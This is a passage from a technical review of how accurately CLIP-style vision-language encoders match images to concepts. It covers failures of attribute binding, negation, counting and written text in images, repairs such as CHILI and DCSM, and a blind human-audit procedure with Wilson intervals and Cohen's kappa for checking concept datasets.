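| Shapes3D (computer-generated) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which give rare labels as much weight as common ones. If they average over "present" and "absent", as the term usually implies, random guessing would have a recall of 0.5, and CLIP's 0.58 on the birds would be only slightly better. LLaVA was more precise than CLIP on faces and birds but worse on Shapes3D, so asking a model about each concept doesn't always give better labels.

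Debole and colleagues suggest that label quality depends on whether the model's training data included similar descriptions and similar images. They think the results on Shapes3D were poor because its images are unlike the training images, even though its colours and shapes are familiar.

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why ordinary accuracy can be misleading when few attributes are present. They trained a layer on CLIP's image embeddings to decide which attributes were relevant to each image. On the birds, 81.0% of its decisions agreed with the labels for the individual photo. They therefore also used the Jaccard index, which ignores attributes that both the model and the labels mark as absent:

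$$J = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11} + M_{10} + M_{01}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of attributes the model correctly marks as present, $M_{10}$ is the number it wrongly marks as present, and $M_{01}$ is the number it misses. On the same photos, the Jaccard index was only 17.6%.

An invented example shows how accuracy can be high while the Jaccard index is low. Suppose a bird has 30 of the 312 attributes, and the model marks 60 as present, 15 of them correctly. The model makes 45 false positives and misses 15 attributes, so its accuracy is 252/312, or 81%. But the Jaccard index is 15/75, or 20%, and three quarters of the attributes the model marks as present are absent.

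Panousis and colleagues trained this layer to help classify birds and counted an attribute as present if its probability exceeded 5%. Their results therefore reflect a model built on CLIP more than CLIP's own scores.

None of these four studies reports precision at $k$. Golbari and colleagues came closer by reporting that many of the top-ranked images in their search for brain-imaging photos didn't clearly show the concept, but they didn't say how many. For now, estimates of a top-ranked set's quality have to rely on indirect evidence about each kind of concept.

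### Objects and scenes

CLIP is best at recognizing kinds of objects. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a fairly small version of CLIP, gave the right name the highest score for 64.4% of ImageNet photos and one of the five highest scores for 89.7%. For about a quarter of the photos, then, the right name ranked second to fifth.

Such near misses may matter little when we choose images by column. If a photo of one dog breed scores slightly higher on another breed's name, it can still rank far above every photo without a dog. The positive set for "dog" would be fine, but the set for either breed might contain some dogs of the other.

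The style of the pictures matters too. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes, the figures in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) fall to 44.2% and 72.1%. If a collection mixes photos and drawings, the positive sets may therefore include too few drawings.

CLIP can also be less accurate when objects have unusual colours. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested an older CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Its best-term accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary test photos but 51.3% on versions with differently coloured objects. For example, a yellow eggplant's match shifted toward "lemon". If colour affects rankings in the same way, the top images for "eggplant" will nearly all be purple, and a concept vector trained on them may represent the colour as well as the vegetable.

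There is less evidence on scenes. Panousis and colleagues also used SUN, which has 717 types of scene and 102 attributes. Their model's decisions agreed with the labels for individual photos 49.9% of the time, with a Jaccard index of 16.8%. But scene attributes are harder to match than scene names, and the lenient 5% cut-off probably led to many false positives. A linear classifier they trained on CLIP's image embeddings named the right scene for 65.8% of photos. This suggests the embeddings contain a lot of information about scenes, but it doesn't show that comparing them with a word would find it.

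### Colours, materials and shapes

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of property using their method, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a CLIP score. They scored 50 computer-generated images from CLEVR, a dataset of simple objects, on phrases such as "red object" and "rubber object", then compared each heat map with the outlines of the objects that fit the phrase.

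| Property | Cosine similarity of heat map and outlines | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.58 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Position | 0.28 | 0.011 |

Colour scores highest on both measures, followed by shape and material. All the correlations are close to zero, so even the colour heat maps match the outlines only loosely.

The test measures which parts of an image CLIP's score comes from, not whether the score is right. A heat map could highlight the only red object in a picture even if that picture scores lower on "red object" than one with nothing red in it. Zhao and colleagues also caution that they used few images and that no heat map explains a model perfectly.

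Selvaraj and colleagues found a further problem with colour in real photos. CLIP tends to give a bird's main colour to its other parts. For one mostly orange bird, the eight highest-scoring attributes included an orange bill, tail, throat, breast, forehead and wing. They also included "black throat", which scored 0.256 compared with 0.283 for "orange throat", although the two can hardly both be right. After training on some human labels, the model's top attributes for this bird included a black wing instead.

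CLIP can therefore be useful for finding orange birds but unreliable for finding birds with orange wings. This weakness may also contribute to its poor results on Shapes3D, where the object and its background vary in colour, because a score for "red" is less useful if it doesn't show which of them is red.

Adding an object to the property doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhao and colleagues scored 60 COCO photos against a word that fit each photo, such as "horse", and against phrases that added a correct or an incorrect word. For a photo with a young horse but no white one, they compared "young horse" and "white horse" with "horse". Correct phrases usually scored higher than the single word, but incorrect phrases scored about the same as it because the score still came mainly from the horse.

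When CLIP ranks images for "white horse", white horses should have an advantage, but a clear photo of a brown horse may outrank one in which a white horse appears small. Similarly, a plain shirt could outrank a striped one for "striped shirt". Checking the top images separately for the adjective matters more than checking them for the noun.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much individual words contributed to the score, using the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions. Human ratings of the words' concreteness explained 32% of the variation, with concrete words contributing more. This is a reason to prefer terms like "wooden" to terms like "sturdy", although a large contribution doesn't prove that the match is correct.

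None of these tests reports separate results for patterns such as stripes or spots. Stripes have a concrete appearance, as colours do, but they can be small, and many striped things are mainly recognisable as something else. It would therefore be risky to assume that CLIP matches "striped" as accurately as "red".

### Parts, sizes and relations

The results of Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that, when a concept is part of an object, CLIP finds objects that usually have that part, whether or not it is visible. This can give a usable positive set for "wheel", since most photos of cars show wheels. It works less well for "ink cartridge", one of their ImageNet concepts, because the cartridge is normally inside the pen.

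CLIP can also match an animal with parts it doesn't have. In one example from Selvaraj and colleagues, the eight highest-scoring concepts for a chimpanzee included hooves, tusks and horns. The scores shown were all 0.012 or 0.013, so the order of the concepts depended on tiny differences. If the scores for all 85 concepts add up to 1, these are close to the average of 0.0118.

Size and position words score lowest in the CLEVR test, with similarities of 0.46 and 0.28. They are harder than colours because they compare objects. The same cube can be to the left of one object and to the right of another. When Zhao and colleagues changed "sphere" to "left sphere", the match between heat map and outline stayed the same. A set of images for "left of" or "larger than" would probably just contain the objects named in the phrase.

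### Newer encoders

Encoders released since the original CLIP are better at fine detail, but they still have these problems. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports average scores of 18.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 35.6% for SigLIP 2 on MMVP, a benchmark that tests subtle visual differences. SigLIP 2's scores ranged from 6.7% to 80% across nine kinds of difference. The scores for individual kinds are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each kind seems to have only 15 test items, and one or two items can change a score a lot.

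SigLIP 2 also scored 49.0% on a test of relations and 50.4% on a test of attributes. These are probably the tests that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced, in which the model chooses between a correct caption and one with its words swapped. If so, guessing would score 50%, and SigLIP 2 was no better than chance at telling which attribute or role belongs to which object.

Switching from CLIP's loss to SigLIP's accounts for little of the progress in recognizing objects. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* trained the same CLIP model further on the same 12 million image-text pairs, once with each loss. ImageNet accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.3% with CLIP's loss and to 66.3% with SigLIP's.

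The best encoder can also depend on the images. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares four encoders as tools for explaining other models. SigLIP did best on CelebA's faces, while CLIP was slightly ahead of it on COCO-Stuff. Testing two or three encoders on a few hundred labelled images from the actual pool is safer than relying on a general ranking.

### Medical and other specialist images

Unlike ordinary photos, specialist images often bear little resemblance to CLIP's training data, and the names of their concepts seldom appear in captions. Selvaraj and colleagues tested 31 white blood cell attributes that specialists use in diagnosis, replacing CLIP with PLIP, a similar model trained on images of cells and tissue. PLIP's accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary network that predicted the attributes directly. Its similarity scores were therefore unreliable even though it was trained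 on images from the right field.

*Concepts Worth Having* supports the same conclusion, as it found that LF-CBM's concept predictions for skin lesions were only slightly better than guessing. Neither test covers X-rays or other scans. These differ even more from ordinary photos, so good results on birds or cars are weak evidence that CLIP will match scans correctly.

The problem is milder for monuments. On MonumAI, photos of the right architectural style scored only 1.4 points higher than photos of another style, compared with 4.4 to 4.5 points between classes on ImageNet. The gap is smaller partly because both groups of MonumAI photos show buildings, while ImageNet's pairs were as different as a clock and a goldfish. The MonumAI concepts also included rare terms that CLIP may have learned little about, such as "serliana", a three-part opening with an arch in the middle.

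### Expected reliability by kind of concept

The ratings in this table are estimates based on these tests, and they apply to unchecked CLIP scores. The last column lists questions these tests leave unanswered.

| Kind of concept | Main evidence | Expected reliability | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Right name first for 64% of ImageNet photos and in the top five for 90% | High on ordinary photos, lower on sketches and unusual colours | Precision at $k$ |
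| Scenes | Jaccard index of 17% for scene attributes, from a model trained on CLIP embeddings | Probably good for common scene names, poor for detailed attributes | Raw CLIP scores, precision at $k$ |
| Main colour of an object | Best match between heat maps and objects in CLEVR (0.67) | Fairly good | Presence and absence in real photos |
| Colour of a part | A bird's main colour also scores high for its other parts | Poor | Error rate for each colour and part |
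| Materials | Heat-map similarity of 0.58 | Uncertain, probably moderate | Real photos, precision at $k$ |
| Shapes | Heat-map similarity of 0.60 | Uncertain, probably moderate | Real photos, precision at $k$ |
| Patterns such as stripes | No separate results | Unknown | All three measures |
| Parts | AUROC of 0.49 to 0.55 within a class, but clear differences between classes | Good for finding objects that usually have the part, close to chance for telling whether it is visible | Human presence labels for birds, precision at $k$ |
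| Size and position | Heat-map similarities of 0.46 and 0.28 | Poor | Real photos |
| Relations between objects | 49% for SigLIP 2, probably equal to guessing | Poor | Ranking images for a relation |
| Blood-cell attributes | 43% accuracy with PLIP, compared with 66% for an ordinary network | Poor | Precision at $k$, X-rays and other scans |

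## Why does CLIP match images to the wrong concepts, and what reduces the errors?

CLIP matches images to the wrong concepts for several reasons. Some errors come from what captions leave out, and others from compressing a whole image or phrase into a single vector. A fix for one cause may not help with another and can make it worse.

### Concepts that the context suggests

Captions that mention beaks nearly always accompany pictures of birds, and captions seldom say when a beak is hidden. Training therefore moves the text embedding of "beak" toward bird pictures in general. As a result, a photo of a duck asleep with its beak under its wing can score high on "beak" and end up in the positive set. The best evidence for this mechanism is the comparison in the last section, where photos of the right class scored almost the same whether or not they showed the concept.

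Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a repair called CHILI, short for Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability. It relies on the fact that a vision transformer builds its image vector by addition. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds some information from every patch. If we multiply each of these additions by the text embedding, the CLIP score splits into

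$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h} + \varepsilon$$

where $A_{i,l,h}$ is the part of the score that head $h$ in layer $l$ takes from patch $i$, and $\varepsilon$ collects everything that doesn't pass through the heads. For a single head, the values over all patches form a heat map.

CHILI smooths each heat map with a median filter, because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole picture in a few patches with extreme values. It then compares the map's above-average region with the true outline of the concept, using images for which outlines exist. The overlap, measured as IoU, gives the head a weight:

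$$w_{l,h} = \text{average of } \left(1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a head whose overlap is always 0.5 gets a weight of 0.63, and one whose overlap is always 0.1 gets 0.18. The new score is the sum of the smoothed maps, each multiplied by its head's weight.

CHILI assigns these weights to heads, not patches. It has no outline of the beak in a new photo, so it can't simply discard the background. Instead, it gives more weight to heads that usually draw on the right part of the image, which also amplifies anything those heads take from the wrong part in this photo.

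The table shows how well each score separates photos that contain the concept from photos of the same class that don't, and how accurately a CBM built on that score predicts the class.

| Dataset | AUROC, full score | AUROC, CHILI | CBM accuracy, full score | CBM accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

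CHILI lowers accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, but its benefit is also small. The highest AUROC is 0.596, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Locate-then-correct, an earlier method that also looks for the heads responsible, reached 0.566 on ImageNet and did practically as well as CHILI on the bird images. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to treating each head as having a single function and ignoring how one layer's output changes what later layers do. They don't report whether the finished CBMs' concept predictions improved, which class accuracy doesn't measure.

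CHILI needs no further training of CLIP, but it needs outlines of the concepts, which are among the most expensive labels to make. Someone who has outlines for "wheel" already has a set of wheel images, so the method would save more work if weights learned on some concepts also worked for others. These experiments don't test that separately.

### Attributes linked to the wrong object

Suppose we search for a red cube and get a picture of a blue cube next to a red ball. The picture contains a cube and something red, but the cube isn't red. This is a failure of binding, the linking of an attribute to its object. The same error in an image set for "striped shirt" would be a picture of a man in a plain shirt under a striped awning.

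As explained earlier, captions rarely force CLIP to learn which attribute goes with which object. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better captions wouldn't be enough, because no model that gives each image and text one unit vector and compares them by cosine can do everything we want. They list four conditions:

1. An image is closer to the names of the objects in it than to other names, and two images of the same object are closer to each other than to images of something else.
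2. An image of a red cube is closer to "red" than an image of a blue cube is, and swapping the colours of two objects changes the embedding.
3. Changing an object's position, or the spatial relation between two objects, changes the embedding.
4. A text and its negation are less similar than other pairs of texts, an image of a dog is further from "no dog" than from any other text, and "no dog" and "no cat" are closer together than "dog" and "cat".

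The paper's abstract claims that no such model can meet any two of these conditions at once, but the body argues only that no such model can meet the first condition together with any of the others.

For binding, it goes as follows. Write $i(x)$ for the embedding of an image of object $x$. A picture of a cube and a ball should be as close as possible to both single-object images and as far as possible from images of all other objects. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added, the best position is the normalised sum

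$$i(x, y) = \frac{i(x) + i(y)}{\lVert i(x) + i(y) \rVert}$$

Now colour the cube red. The new picture should stay close to the ordinary cube but move toward the text embedding $t(a)$ of "red", so

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

where $\delta$ is small. The size of the shift, $p$, depends only on the angle between the object and the attribute. Cubes and balls have no special connection with red, so $p$ is the same for both, and "blue" has its own shift $q$. Adding a red cube and a blue ball gives, before normalisation,

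$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

If CLIP embeds an image as the sum of vectors for its colors and shapes, a picture of a red cube and a blue ball gets the same embedding as a picture of a blue cube and a red ball, so any caption matches both equally well.

#### How strong is the proof?

The algebra is right, but it needs more than the four conditions. The first condition only requires some similarities to be higher than others, whereas Kang and colleagues require the best possible position, which is a single point. With a limited list of objects, we could move the two pictures' embeddings slightly apart without reversing any of the required inequalities. This would satisfy the second condition, which only requires the embeddings to differ. Kang and colleagues state that their result holds when the embeddings contain random noise, but that doesn't cover a shift that consistently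 depends on the pairing.

The cancelling sum is doubtful too. Real CLIP image embeddings have an average far from zero, which is why mean-centring changes them so much.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) turns the impossibility into a trade-off. Take the captions "red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball", and suppose both have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral vector that ignores the pairing. Each is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ away from that vector, so they are at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. The right caption can't outscore the wrong one by more than this distance on any image:

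$$\text{margin} \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

At $\delta = 0$ the margin is zero, which is the collapse that Kang and colleagues describe. But at $\delta = 0.01$ the limit on the margin is 0.28, which is wider than the range in which most real scores seem to fall. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 reached only about 25% of its limit, so its poor binding seems to come more from what it learned than from the geometry.

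CLIP's image and text encoders each record much of the information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing an image with a text loses it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to recover these pairings from frozen CLIP embeddings, with an accuracy of 0.96 on CLEVR scenes. As a control, the paper trained encoders to recognise attributes while ignoring which objects they belonged to. These encoders scored only 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text on the same test.

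*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes this as a misalignment between the two encoders. It proposes that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of its objects' embeddings, and each object's embedding is roughly the sum of its concepts' embeddings. If both sums were exact, the scene's embedding would not show which concepts belong to which object, as in the proof. Small deviations from these sums must therefore encode the pairing, and they apparently don't correspond between images and text.

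#### Keeping the patches and the words

Kang and colleagues' remedy keeps CLIP's embedding of every image patch and text token, instead of using a single vector for the whole image and another for the whole caption. It computes the cosine similarity of each patch-token pair, which gives a grid with a row for each token and a column for each patch. They call this grid a dense cosine similarity map (DCSM). Words like "above" and "not" don't correspond to anything visible, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns that mark which word was there. A small convolutional network then converts the grid into one score. It needed only about 20,000 training examples, each with a contrasting picture and caption.

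The table compares accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/16, the newer SigLIP, and the DCSM method on top of the same ViT-B/16.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP | DCSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in computer-generated scenes | 25% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 39.9% |
| Binding, Natural Colors Dataset | 50% | 63.1% | 53.6% | 95.7% |
| Attributes in real photos | 50% | 61.8% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25% | 30.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
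| Negation in COCO captions | 25% | 41.5% | 26.3% | 48.6% |

These are large gains for so little training, especially for spatial relations, but 39.9% is still too low to rely on. NegCLIP, a CLIP model trained further on captions with swapped words, did better on attributes in real photos, scoring 72.4%. Most of the DCSM training captions were templates that named two objects, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with a single word like "striped".

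It also needs more storage and computation than ordinary CLIP. With 197 vectors per image instead of one, 50,000 probe images take up about 20 GB instead of 0.1 GB, and the small network has to run on every pair of image and term. Ranking the images with ordinary CLIP first and rescoring only the top few hundred is more practical.

When a concept is a phrase, it can be enough to find which word the image doesn't support. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to calculate each word's contribution to a CLIP score and flags words whose contribution is clearly negative. Given a picture of a plain shirt and the phrase "striped shirt", it should ideally flag "striped". When one noun in a caption had been swapped for a similar one, the method found it 73% of the time with a ViT-B/32 and 84% with a ViT-H/14. On 400 captions in which people had marked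 errors of various kinds, it succeeded only 19% and 35% of the time. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how well it would work on adjectives.

#### Learning from a few labelled concepts

Selvaraj and colleagues address the tendency to give a bird's main colour to all its parts. They leave CLIP unchanged and add a correction to each score:

$$c_j = x \cdot t_j + \bar{p} \cdot w_j$$

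The first term is the ordinary score for concept $j$. In the second, $\bar{p}$ is the normalised average of the image's patch vectors, and $w_j$ is a set of weights learned for this concept. Training combines three losses. One uses human concept labels on a few images per class, and another trains a classifier on the concept scores. The third is a contrastive loss that makes concept scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

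| Dataset | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after | Class accuracy before | Class accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 24.43% | 63.53% | 75.84% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL10 (objects and animals) | 58.85% | 77.48% | 95.63% | 98.47% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 49.02% | 81.13% | 90.14% | 93.20% |

On the white blood cells from the last section, the method raised PLIP's attribute accuracy from 42.56% to 64.19%, close to that of the ordinary network.

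These gains show that CLIP's patch vectors contain information that the raw scores miss. However, the contrastive loss could make context errors worse, because it pulls the sleeping duck's score for "beak" toward the scores of other ducks, whose beaks are visible. Some of the improvement may also come from recognising the class better. AwA2 gives every animal of a species the same labels, so a model can match them perfectly without detecting the attribute. A fairer test would compare images of one class that differ in the concept, as in the test of CHILI.

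The correction also works only for concepts on the labelled list. Adding a concept requires new labels and more training, so the correction suits a fixed set of 312 bird attributes much better than an open list of 20,000 words.

### Negation

Searching with CLIP for "a shirt with no stripes" is a poor way to find images without stripes to use as negatives. CLIP tends to return striped shirts, because "stripes" affects the text embedding far more than "no" does. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions in CLIP's training data contain a negation.

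*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses the right description of an image from four. On photos from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer named things in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it was about something missing from the picture. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP does worse than guessing because a wrong answer for a photo of a dog might be "This image does not include a dog", which a model that ignores "not" scores as a very good match.

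Alhamoud and colleagues also generated millions of captions with negations and trained CLIP further on them. CLIP then ranked the right image in its top five for 57.8% of negated COCO captions, up from 48.0%. Further training on the same images with their ordinary captions instead gave 54.5%, so only about a third of the gain came from the negations. Adding multiple-choice training raised accuracy on the four-way questions from 39.2% to 54.4%, but the top-five figure fell to 51.9%.

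Even these retrieval figures are hard to interpret. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that NegBench counts only one image per caption as correct, although many COCO images may show, for example, a kitchen with no person in it. They instead used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to check first whether each retrieved image fit the rest of the query, and then whether the excluded object was missing.

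| Model | Top image fits the rest of the query | It also lacks the excluded object |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| CLIP trained on the negated captions | 49.0% | 42.7% |
| NegCLIP | 60.9% | 51.7% |

NegCLIP seems much better at negation mostly because it got better at finding the rest of the scene. Among the otherwise suitable images, 84%, 87% and 85% lacked the excluded object for the three models (the second column divided by the first). These percentages are probably also high because the queries are easy. Most photos of skateboarders have no handbag in them, so a model can satisfy "no handbag" by ignoring it.

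Sammani and colleagues also looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder by training a linear classifier to tell 4,000 captions from their negated versions. It was at least 99% accurate in a middle layer, which may only mean that the encoder registers words like "no" and "without". But when they moved the text representation slightly in the direction the classifier had found, the share of suitable images in the top five rose from 44.9% to 53.3% on 900 short queries, compared with 49.8% for the model trained on millions of negated captions. For the top image alone, that model was slightly better according to two of the three judges.

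Even a text encoder that handled negation perfectly might not help much with negatives. Suppose "not striped" had the opposite embedding to "striped". Each image's score would then be $x \cdot (-t) = -(x \cdot t)$, which reverses the "striped" ranking. The search would return the lawns and other easy negatives that ranked lowest for "striped".

Kang and colleagues also use this opposite embedding to derive their contradiction for negation. If "no dog" is the opposite of "dog" and "no cat" the opposite of "cat", the two minus signs cancel, so "no dog" and "no cat" are exactly as similar as "dog" and "cat". The fourth condition requires them to be more similar. This contradiction concerns similarities between texts, so it has little bearing on which images we get.

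To find plain shirts, it works better to express the negation outside CLIP by combining two columns, as in the earlier search for hard negatives. *SpaceVLM* (2025) builds on a similar idea. It treats a concept as a region on the sphere of embeddings, bounded by a similarity threshold, and excludes a concept by avoiding its region. Its evidence for such boundaries comes from CIFAR-100, whose classes are kinds of objects. A clean boundary is much less likely for parts of objects, because their presence barely changes the scores.

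### Number

"Two zebras" can return one zebra or a whole herd. The normalised sum from the binding proof suggests one reason. If a picture of two zebras is the sum of two zebra embeddings, then

$$\frac{i(x) + i(x)}{\lVert i(x) + i(x) \rVert} = i(x)$$

and the second zebra makes no difference. Real embeddings don't follow this formula exactly, since a herd looks different from a single animal in other ways. Kang and colleagues mention counting as a known weakness but leave it out of their analysis, and they cite an earlier attempt to teach CLIP to count to ten by changing its training data. For a concept set, it is simpler to let CLIP find the zebras and an object detector count them.

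### Words written in the picture

A plain cardboard box with "apple" printed on it can score high on "apple". Pictures of shop signs, packaging and book covers often have captions that repeat the visible words, so reading those words helps CLIP find the right caption.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described how text in an image can mislead CLIP. When a handwritten label reading "iPod" was attached to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The problem remains, and the 2025 work on CLIP-free concept bottleneck models cited it as a reason not to train on CLIP's scores. Newer encoders also learn from captions that repeat visible text, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. Tests of binding and negation aren't designed to detect it, so a model can do well on them and still have the problem.

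The risk that CLIP matches an image because of writing in it depends on the concept. Few objects have "striped" written on them, but "bakery", "taxi" and many brand names appear in pictures mainly as words. A text-recognition program can flag top-ranked images in which the concept term is written. Blurring the writing and scoring the image again then shows whether the high score depended on it. A photo of a real bakery with a bakery sign is a correct match, but a concept vector trained mostly on signs may represent lettering more than bread.

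### Common words, rare words and phrasing

In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) studied how word choice affects the scores of CLIP ViT-L/14. They used over 48,000 image-sentence pairs. Each sentence came with a matching image and a non-matching one that differed in the subject, the verb or the object. They also counted how often each word occurs in about 13 million captions similar to CLIP's training data.

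Sentences with more frequent words scored higher on both the matching and the non-matching images, and the difference between the two scores hardly changed. A higher baseline doesn't change which images rank highest for a term, and rescaling each term's scores corrects for it when we compare terms.

This result doesn't show whether CLIP recognises rare concepts as well as common ones. Castro and colleagues analysed frequency for words that were true of both images. If the sentence is "a girl sits on grass" and the wrong image shows a dog sitting on grass, the analysis covers "sit" and "grass", but not "girl". The result therefore means that common words elsewhere in the sentence don't make the wrong image harder to spot. The sentences also describe everyday scenes, which are very different from specialised concepts such as "serliana".

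For rare terms, CLIP probably returns images of whatever the word resembles or usually accompanies. A search for "serliana" might return Italian buildings in general. A description such as "a three-part opening with an arch in the middle" uses words that are more common in CLIP's training data, but it also adds a number and a spatial relation, which CLIP handles poorly. Ranking the pool by similarity to a few example images avoids the text encoder.

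Castro and colleagues found that CLIP separated matching from non-matching images less well when sentences had only about three words, and better when they were longer. Longer sentences give more clues about the image, so padding a concept term with uninformative words may not help. CLIP also picked the right image less often when the wrong image didn't match the sentence's verb (81%) than when it didn't match the subject (87%) or the object (89%). A term like "running" may therefore need more checking than "runner".

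### What newer encoders have improved

Encoders newer than the original CLIP make fewer errors caused by missed visual detail. The clearest example is SigLIP 2, which scores higher than the original CLIP on subtle visual differences. This should make it better at matching images to concepts such as small parts and fine patterns, when the concept is what distinguishes the images.

Binding has improved much less. The first SigLIP scored below CLIP on all five tests in the table above, and SigLIP 2 probably did no better than guessing in the tests described earlier. These models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the sigmoid loss caused the poor results, but judging each pair separately hasn't solved binding.

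Larger and newer models haven't solved negation either. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from a ViT-B to a ViT-H, which has about seven times as many parameters, and SigLIP and Apple's AIMV2 didn't beat the original CLIP on the multiple-choice questions. Special training gives modest gains. With SmartCLIP, a recent variant of CLIP, *HANCLIP* (2026) raised the share of negated captions for which the right image ranked first from 43.75% to 46.29%. These figures come from NegBench, so they may not count some correct images.

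It is harder to tell whether a better image encoder would reduce context errors, because Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only CLIP's vision transformers. An encoder that captures more visual detail could detect that the beak isn't visible and still give the duck a high score for "beak", since its training captions also don't mention what is hidden.

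## How can a CLIP-built concept dataset be checked before use?

CLIP's scores for individual images don't measure how many images in a set show the concept. The most direct way to find out is to have people label a random sample.

### Deciding what counts

The researcher should write down what counts as showing the concept before looking at CLIP's choices. A rule for "striped" could be "one object or animal has at least three visible parallel bands of alternating colour". The researcher also has to decide borderline cases in advance, such as a zebra too far away for its stripes to show, the shadow of a blind on a wall, or a car with a single racing stripe. Someone who decides them while looking at CLIP's choices will be tempted to count them as correct.

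It matters that the question asks raters whether the concept is "visible", because they know that cars have wheels and may otherwise answer "yes" to "wheel" for a close-up of a car's roof. CLIP makes the same error.

### A blind audit by two people

1. Draw 100 images at random from the positive set and 100 from the negative set.
2. Shuffle them together and hide the scores, ranks and class names.
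3. Have two people separately answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for each image.
4. Ask a third person to settle the disagreements.
5. Calculate the share of correct images in each set, with an interval.

The shuffling and hiding prevent raters from guessing the expected answer. Someone who knows that an image ranked high for "striped" will look harder for stripes.

Suppose 88 of the 100 positives are correct. Another random sample would give a slightly different number, and the Wilson interval shows how far off the first one could be. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ images, it is

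$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p$ = 0.88 and $n$ = 100, this gives 0.866 ± 0.064, or about 80% to 93%. If 352 of 400 were correct, the interval would shrink to 84% to 91%. If none of the 100 negatives shows stripes, up to 3.7% of the negative set still could. A set of only 100 images needs no interval, because the raters can label all of it.

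The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the raters, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that, out of 100 positives, both raters say "yes" to 84, both say "no" to 8, and they disagree on the other 8. They agree on 92%, but two people who each said "yes" to a random 88% would agree on about 79% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.92 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79), or about 0.62. A kappa this far below 1 suggests the written rule is still unclear.

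Paid online raters make more mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine raters label each image for clear concepts such as "lizard", and about 13% of the individual answers were wrong. At that error rate, a set that is 88% correct would look only 78% correct with one rater per image.

Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers with Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of the images shows the concept and each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, two "yes" answers give a probability of

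$$\frac{(1-\eta)^2\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^2\,\pi + \eta^2(1-\pi)}$$

With $\eta$ = 0.13, an image that two raters both label positive has an over 99% chance of showing the concept in a set that is 90% correct, but only a 31% chance if the concept occurs in 1% of the images. Two such raters are therefore enough to confirm positives in a mostly correct set, but not to find the few striped images among random negatives. The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for borderline images.

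Each answer in that study cost 0.4 cents, so two raters for 200 images cost $1.60. Auditing 20,000 terms this way would cost $32,000, so a large project would have to audit a random sample of its terms.

### Why the top five images overstate quality

Papers often show a concept's five highest-scoring images as evidence that a method works. Even if these were a random sample, five correct out of five would be compatible with a set that is only 57% correct. Top-scoring images are also usually more likely to be correct than the rest. If 95% of the top 100 images are correct but only 75% of the next 400, the whole set is 79% correct, although the top five will probably all be right.

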